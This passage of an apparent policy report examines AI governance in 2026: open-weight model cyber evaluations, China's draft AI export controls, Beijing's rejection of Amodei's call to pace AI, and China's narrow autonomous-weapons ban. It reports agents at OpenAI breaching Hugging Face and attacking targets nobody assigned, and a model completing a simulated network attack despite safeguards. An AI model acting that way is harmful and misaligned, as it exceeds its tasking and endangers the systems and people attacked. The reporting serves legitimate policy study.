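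Arguments for openness can be sound even when they serve a commercial motive, and Western companies have a commercial motive for keeping weights private. Scientific American also quotes Dean W. Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, warning that the dominance of open weights could bring "full AI communism". He is partly objecting to giving away something that OpenAI sells.

Open weights also have many Western defenders. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could scrutinise them. That month, a US Commerce Department agency advised the Biden administration to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish models, partly to compete with China, and OpenAI released two open-weight models a few weeks later. The disagreement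 is therefore mainly between companies with different business models, although the strongest closed models are now American and many of the strongest open ones are Chinese.

### How dangerous the open models are

Governments have tested several of these models, mostly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

UK AISI compared two open models, V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

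Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, concludes that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the openly available one is shrinking. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps its weights private.) The tests of Kimi K3 complicate that conclusion. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, published them jointly with the British institute on 23 July, four days before the weights came out:

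| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score for writing attacks on known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Far higher |
| Attacks that could run any code on the target, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 had improved on GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the strongest American models, which had made an unusually large leap in April. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying the network attack, which it completed in full in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it is directed to and given a way in.

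These results can overstate or understate the danger of a real attack. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built to be breakable, which makes an attack look easier than it would be. But UK AISI did not try as hard as a determined attacker would to get the best out of the open models. The two agencies also tested only cyber skills here, so their results don't show whether the models could help with biological weapons.

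The gap matters because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But a gap of four to seven months is short for a hospital or water company that updates its software once a year.

### Second thoughts in Beijing

Chinese officials have become more cautious about open models. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework warned that flaws in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". As a remedy, it called for better assessment of how flaws spread, which does little to stop criminals.

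Cost is another pressure. As Schaefer notes, companies need more revenue as models grow, which makes selling access to a closed model more tempting.

The government then began to consider limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the commerce ministry had led closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance since June 2026. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

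On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those banned from export or exportable only with a licence. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft extends to model weights, and *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that it targets the highest-ranked models. China would therefore treat frontier models as a separate class, unlike in its diplomatic proposals, but mainly to decide who may receive them.

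The ministry's explanation, in Xinhua's account, shows how much depends on the form of the export:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public through open release or research papers | Exempt |
| A company publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Users reach it through an app, website or API | Exempt |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
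| Someone installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the technologies facing an outright ban would include models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class in Chinese data law) and AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

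This arrangement is odd as a safety measure. A company could publish a restricted model to the whole world with an almost automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to install it for a single foreign customer, who can at least be identified. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy, since it protects the open releases that win users abroad. Officials would still learn from the filing what a company is about to publish, and they could later turn the filing into a real check.

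The ministry also gave safety reasons. In its full answers, which JRJ printed, it said it wanted to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, and to keep AI under human control. It noted that other major economies have export controls and promised easier terms for members of WAICO. China will now find it harder to dismiss American chip controls as "overstretching" national security. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, was more open about the competitive motive and told Global Times that the list would stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

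The public comment period closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had not issued a final list, so the licences and bans were not yet in force, but exporters of the listed technologies already had to register. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek. The approval therefore matters for transferring the technology rather than for access to the service.

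### What a red line would have to say about weights

A capability limit affects open and closed models differently. If a closed model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer might argue that filters and monitoring keep the risk acceptable. A developer that publishes the weights cannot argue this, because users can remove the safeguards. The limit would therefore have to specify whether models are tested with or without their safeguards, and for open models only testing without them makes sense.

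Testers would also have to retrain the model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight models in 2025. It trained the larger one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such work takes time, and the joint test of K3 appeared only four days before the weights. Even a thorough test cannot anticipate every later improvement by users, so the limit for publication would need a safety margin. The rule would also have to specify who is responsible when a version modified by someone else exceeds the limit.

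The limit could be temporary. A developer could withhold the weights until defenders had fixed the flaws that the model can exploit, then release the weights. This would suit cyber risks better than biological ones, because a software company can issue a patch in days, while there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to disease.

Enforcement would have to come before publication or target something other than the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, the data centres able to run it are an obvious chokepoint. Controlling data centres would work less well for smaller models, which become more capable each year.

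China could fairly object to a rule that restricted only publication, since it would fall heavily on Chinese companies and leave American ones free to build stronger models in private. A more even rule would require closed developers to admit outside auditors and open developers to wait for a test result before publishing. Both countries would have to enforce it without exception, because a single developer that publishes a dangerous model makes it available everywhere.

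## China's rejection of the September 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies had to improve AI models more slowly, first in democracies and eventually worldwide. As a first step, he proposed putting outside auditors inside closed laboratories. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China. On 14 September, China's foreign and commerce ministries both criticised the essay.

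### How the proposal came about

Support for a slowdown had been growing since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown, and did not mention chip controls.

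Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei still thought a slowdown impossible, because authoritarian states would keep developing AI even if democracies slowed down. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

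His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
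3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Puel considers Anthropic's unilateral measures modest.

Amodei accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he wrote that the democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines this passage at length. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", so he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted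 action against chip smuggling and against China's remote use of data centres abroad.

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the call for a slowdown the same weekend. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

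The first Chinese response was an editorial in the state-run Global Times on 13 September. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editors wrote that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was a "Cold War playbook" against China. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) also quotes his alternative, the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". The commerce ministry more bluntly called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

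Relations were already bad. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, including Anthropic's Claude. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the accusation as groundless.

### What Beijing rejected

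Amodei combined a warning about AI, a request to slow its development, and a policy for keeping China behind. Chinese officials did not respond to all three in the same way.

They said least about Amodei's warning. Guo did not specify whether "fear-mongering" referred to Amodei's fears about AI or his fears about China. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns about loss of control. This was the committee's regular September release, not a reply to Amodei, but it means that a Chinese state body had reached a similar view of the danger before Amodei published his. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

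Guo did not mention the slowdown in his published remarks and called for more development, which amounts to a polite refusal. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years catching up.

State media also attacked Anthropic's motives. Global Times quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Some Western critics shared this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims, though it doesn't make them false, and embedded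 evaluators would make some of them easier to check.

The officials objected most explicitly to the chip controls and the American lead they protect. Stan observes that the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay as if the American government had written it. This was plainly wrong about the slowdown, which President Trump opposed, but the ministry had a better case on chips, because the controls were already in force and Amodei was asking Washington to keep and tighten them. From Beijing's point of view, the plan's restrictions on China were already real, while those on American companies were mostly proposals.

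### A dispute about terms

Chinese officials objected to American companies setting the pace while the US government restricted China's access to chips. This is closer to applicatory contestation. It was not validity contestation of the frontier norm as a whole, because the officials did not deny that frontier AI needs limits. They did contest the validity of a different rule, that one country may withhold AI technology from another for the sake of safety, though China proposed its own export controls a month later.

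The response was also reactive, in Wiener's sense. Neither ministry suggested a different pace, a capability threshold or a test that would apply equally to both countries.

The Chinese experts whom Global Times quoted mostly fit this classification. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile, but his main argument was that Amodei wanted to contain China and have its cooperation at the same time. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute went further, arguing that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its product as decisive for a country's security and for civilisation. If so, China would have reason to refuse any slowdown, even one without chip controls, because few governments would agree to build strategic infrastructure more slowly than they could. A state newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement is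 weak evidence of what Chinese specialists generally think.

Other Chinese experts have supported restraint, including Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 pause letter, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who signed the London statement. A Fudan University centre also studied an earlier Anthropic proposal that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause in training. It set out the supporting evidence, including Anthropic's finding that the length of task models could handle reliably was doubling about every four months. None of these people speaks for the government. The November article in *Qiushi* came closer to an official warning, but it did not call for slowing down either.

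If the official objection really is about terms, Beijing should be more open to a slowdown without chip controls. Nobody with the power to lift the controls has offered that. The employees' July statement came closest, but they addressed it to the American government, so Beijing did not have to answer. China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States later in September, so it was at least still willing to talk after the quarrel over the essay.

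### The refusal in Washington

President Trump rejected the slowdown as firmly as Beijing did, so refusing one is not peculiar to non-Western states. On 13 September he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). He went further than Beijing by also dismissing the risk, calling fears of human extinction a "hoax".

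Some of Trump's supporters read the plan in the opposite way to Global Times. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took the president's side, while the editors of Global Times saw a plan to contain their country. The supporters focused on the US slowdown, which would let Chinese companies catch up, and the editors focused on the chip controls, which would hold those companies back.

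### A limit and a permanent disadvantage

The slowdown and the chip controls depend on each other. By Amodei's rule, if American companies are eight months ahead, they can slow down by up to eight months in total before a Chinese company overtakes them. If chip controls stretch the lead to twenty months, the companies can spend up to twenty on safety. On British hacking tests in mid-2026, good open Chinese models trailed closed ones by only about four to seven months, so without the controls American companies might have little time for a slowdown. In a policy paper that May, Anthropic had aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder.

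The plan relies on the controls to gain time, so they are hard to drop. They also make the plan hard for China to accept, because the Americans gain more time the further China falls behind. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like if the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Some analysts already see the controls as a slowdown that Washington has imposed on China alone.

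Even without chip controls, the form of a limit affects who would accept it. If every country froze its AI at the current level, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. A common speed limit would let both countries advance but would preserve most of the gap. A ceiling on capability, which is how many proposed red lines work, would let China catch up after the United States reached it. Beijing therefore has less reason to resist a red line than a freeze, while Washington has more reason to resist a red line.

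States sometimes accept a limit that leaves them behind their rivals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio from the start, and in 1934, after failing to win parity, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An unequal limit can last for some years if the weaker side gets something it values, but Amodei's plan offered China little beyond a safety benefit that all countries would share.

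### The lead as a safety measure

Those who want to preserve the American lead reply that equality would be more dangerous. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei worried that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", both would have every economic and military reason to keep going. By this argument, a country well ahead has time to stop and fix a problem. Anthropic added in its May paper that democracies must lead because the leading countries will shape the rules for AI, and because the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and repression. In the September essay, Amodei argued that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing.

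A US slowdown might shrink the country's lead over China less than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. How much China would slow depends on how heavily its developers rely on American models, which the two governments dispute.

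The claim that American companies are the careful ones is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay. The incident that alarmed him most happened at OpenAI, and he wrote that similar but less severe ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. The United States had a lead in September, but its president said he would not use it that way.

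Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He also asks what the lead would be in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories.

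ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's timeline. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's later paper moved the decisive moment to 2028. The delay of a year or two makes it harder to say how long the controls would have to last, though it hardly refutes the forecast given how fast AI has advanced. The Toda Peace Institute points out that losing control of AI would also harm members of a democratic coalition. A lead can delay a dangerous Chinese model, but it doesn't give other countries any influence over how China builds it.

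The case for a US lead is therefore strongest in the short term. A lead could provide about a year for safety research if Washington were willing to use the time, but the longer the United States relies on it, the less reason China has to join the third step of Amodei's plan.

Amodei has since written a second essay proposing principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In early December he said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). A freeze would lock in the existing gap between the United States and China, so Beijing would probably ask for relief from the chip controls before agreeing to one.

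## China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed whether to ban autonomous weapons since 2014, long before anyone proposed red lines for frontier models. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. China supports a ban in principle, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban may cover nothing anyone has or plans to build.

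### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Separate protocols cover different kinds of weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

Experts met three times between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

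### Five features

China at first seemed to favour a fairly ordinary treaty. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) asked states to agree on a definition and supported a legally binding protocol, following the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, to "fill the legal gap".

In April 2018 China submitted a second paper, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared with the first. The new paper left out the support for a binding protocol and described autonomous weapons by five features:

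- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

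A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban would cover only their use. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a campaign for a treaty, counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms.

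The 2018 list, as Kania quotes it, does not specify whether a weapon needs all five features. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It repeated the five features with minor changes and proposed a legal ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with four of them would fall outside the proposed ban.

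China also wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should include, but not be limited to, these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, even though the open-ended wording sounds as if it could widen it. The researcher Gerald Mako finds in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China kept the same cumulative threshold in the expert talks through 2025.

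### Why a longer list makes a smaller ban

Let F1 be the set of all lethal weapons, F2 the set of all weapons that work without human involvement, and so on up to F5. A ban on weapons with all five features covers only the overlap:

Ban = F1 ∩ F2 ∩ F3 ∩ F4 ∩ F5

The ban covers only weapons that have all five features, so requiring a sixth could remove weapons from the ban but never add any. The ban also cannot cover more weapons than have the rarest feature. If nobody builds a weapon with one of the features, the ban covers nothing, however common the other four are.

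Suppose there are 100 weapon designs. Ninety are lethal, thirty work without human involvement, five cannot be stopped, two are indiscriminate and one evolves. A ban on weapons with all five features would cover at most one design, while a ban on weapons with any of the five would cover at least ninety. The second ban would be absurd because it would outlaw ordinary rifles. A more sensible rule would ban lethal autonomous weapons that have at least one of the other three features. Drafters of a ban on frontier AI would also have to decide whether a system must have all the listed features or just one to be banned.

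The word "all" matters a great deal when the definition is applied to real weapons. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose its software picks out armoured vehicles on its own, but an operator watches and can recall the drone until the last few seconds. The table compares this munition with a version that has no recall link and with a buried anti-personnel mine.

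| Feature | Munition with recall | Munition without recall | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human involvement throughout | Arguably not, since an operator supervises | Yes, after launch | Yes, once laid |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |
| Under China's proposed ban? | No | No | No |

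The recall link is enough to keep the first munition out of the ban, as Kania observed of any weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down. Without the link, the munition would still fall outside the ban, because it attacks only certain targets and does not learn. Diplomats would call the mine automatic rather than autonomous, and other agreements already restrict mines. The mine is still a useful test of the definition, because it kills whoever steps on it and nobody can intervene, yet it has only four of the five features.

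The laws of war also forbid indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that an army cannot direct at a military target. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. Any weapon that met China's fourth condition would therefore already be illegal, whether or not it met the other four. A new treaty could go further by banning the development of such weapons, but China's 2018 proposal covered only their use. The blinding laser protocol, China's preferred model, bans use and transfer but not development.

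Armed forces have little reason to want a weapon that meets China's definition of unacceptable. Kania doubts that China's military would use fully autonomous weapons, since its command culture depends on centralised control and its commanders hesitate to give even humans much autonomy. A 2011 entry in the military's dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that did this reliably would not be indiscriminate, so the ban China's diplomats propose would not cover it.

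### The case for a narrow ban

China argued in the 2022 paper that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. Much of the technology has civilian uses, and autonomy in a reconnaissance drone, for example, raises no humanitarian concern if it plays no part in killing. China also considered an agreed definition the key to negotiating any practical controls. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post that quotes an article from the Chinese Journal of International Politics, reports that Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not regard the definition as narrow.

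The argument about definitions has some merit, since a treaty that doesn't specify which weapons it bans is hard to obey or enforce. Narrow bans can also work. The blinding laser protocol bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. But when states adopted it in 1995, a Chinese company was already marketing a laser weapon that could blind people, whereas China's five-feature ban covers no comparable product.

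A narrow ban could also be a starting point for broader rules, but Kania saw a risk that banning only these weapons would implicitly legitimise semi-autonomous and even fully autonomous weapons outside the definition. Which effect is stronger would depend partly on what rules the treaty set for the weapons it allowed.

### Weapons in neither category

China's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding than its ban. In the 2022 paper, such weapons may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". Humans can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, meaning that they can tell soldiers from civilians, do not cause excessive civilian harm, and let users take care to avoid it.

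The munition without a recall link fails this test because nobody can suspend it after launch. It therefore falls into neither category, since it also lacks two of the five features that would make it unacceptable. China did not explain what should happen to such weapons. On a generous reading, governments would have to modify them or keep them out of service. Mako instead reads the framework as allowing autonomy in any weapon that lacks even one of the five features, provided that humans have an "appropriate" role.

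Even on the generous reading, China's position is weak because its binding rule would demand little. China wants an international legal ban on unacceptable weapons, but wants each country to decide on the more demanding measures for acceptable ones "based on their own national situation". Outsiders could hardly check compliance with those measures because, as Mako notes, China and the other major powers disclose little about how they review the legality of new weapons.

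The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already used weaker language on one point of human control in a 2021 position paper on military AI. It wrote that weapons "must be under human control", but asked only for "efforts" to ensure that humans could suspend them at any time. In 2022 China also proposed its familiar phrases about people's well-being and AI for good as principles for ethical norms that countries might draw up first.

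Chinese diplomats have sometimes set a much broader goal. MIRI quotes Ambassador Zhang Jun's July 2023 "stop button" speech to the Security Council, in which he also asked countries to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". China's proposed ban would permit a loitering munition that chose a vehicle and killed its crew, but this would plausibly count as autonomous machine killing, whether or not someone could have recalled the munition.

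### Conditional support and open refusal

China has still been more willing to discuss a treaty than the United States or Russia. Reuters (2026) reports that both of those countries oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is sufficient. When China endorsed a ban in 2018, the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all explicitly rejected one.

However, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports negotiating a binding instrument only "when the conditions are mature". China first wants consensus on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules should cover. These are among the hardest questions in the talks, and under the consensus rule China could reject every definition except its own. A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate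 forum and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but did not mention a binding instrument.

China's votes fit this position. On 6 November 2025, 156 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution urging the experts to complete the elements of an instrument. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. China also abstained in 2023 on the committee's first such resolution, which the United States supported and India and Russia opposed. Abstaining is consistent with a sincere preference for the CCW, but it also lets a government avoid choosing between the majority and the other military powers.

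China's objection is mostly what Zimmermann and colleagues call applicatory, because China accepts a prohibition but disputes which weapons fall under it. The United States and Russia come closer to contesting validity, since they deny that a new binding rule should exist. Their refusal is a bigger obstacle to a treaty than China's definition is. But if they agreed to a treaty, China's definition could leave it with almost nothing to prohibit.

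The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed a much broader set of rules since 2021. It wants to ban both autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit their targets, where and for how long they operate, and how humans supervise them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made almost the same two demands in November 2026.

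Under the ICRC's proposal, a single ground is enough to ban a weapon. The munition that targets armoured vehicles would be restricted, but it would be illegal if programmed to target soldiers on foot, even with a recall link. A weapon that learned in unpredictable ways would be illegal even if someone could switch it off. In August 2026 António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", according to *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

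Armies would be harder to persuade to accept this proposal because it would constrain weapons they want. A treaty on these terms might have to proceed without the largest military powers, as the Mine Ban Treaty has.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The parties to the CCW began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They wanted to finish it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the leaders, so the demand for a strict rule was not purely Western.

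The talks on that mandate collapsed early on 21 November after an all-night session. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia also cited one of its earlier papers on balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. China calls for that balance in very similar words.

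The conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will not decide whether it is binding until the experts have drafted it. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

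Because the United States and Russia opposed a treaty mandate, China did not have to show what it would accept in a binding text. China will find it harder to avoid doing so over the next two years, when the experts have to write provisions. If it lets them ban weapons that have only some of the five features in its definition, its support for a treaty will mean much more than it has so far. If it insists on all five, other governments will have to choose between a ban with little effect and no agreement.

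### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on

The United States and China have made more progress with each other on a much narrower question. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words.

The nuclear statement is also narrow, but in a different way from China's weapons definition. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and sets only one condition, that humans control that decision. An AI system that could order a launch would therefore break the commitment even if it was accurate, predictable and easy to switch off. But the statement doesn't prevent AI from analysing warnings or recommending a launch to a president who has a few minutes to decide, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems. Neither government gave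 up much by agreeing to it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision.

The military understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and vaguer. Outsiders know of it through Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who described it on television while American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

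A rule about any military decision would cover a munition choosing which vehicle to hit, whereas a rule about major operations would cover only the order to begin an attack. Being "involved" could also mean anything from approving each target to receiving a report. Xi's call for human control, in the official Chinese account of the meeting, is too general to resolve either ambiguity. Until Beijing publishes its own version of the military understanding, readers cannot compare the two sides' texts as they can with the 2024 statement.

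Under the weaker version, a commander could order an attack and release a thousand loitering munitions that each choose their own target. The understanding would permit this because a human would have started the operation. China's 2022 definition would also permit it, provided the munitions could be recalled.

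## India's move from safety to impact and inclusion

China has mostly responded to proposed limits by arguing over their terms and definitions. In February 2026, India helped decide what governments would discuss by hosting the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It focused the summit on access, skills and economic growth, though the series had already been moving away from frontier risk for almost two years.

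### How the series lost the word "safety"

Britain called the Bletchley meeting in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit, but the titles of the next three summits left out "safety": the AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), the AI Action Summit in Paris (February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

Work on AI safety continued after the summits dropped "safety" from their name. Britain set up an AI safety institute to test frontier models, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union followed, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the "Bletchley effect". At the Seoul summit, governments proposed a network of these institutes, but they also gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety.

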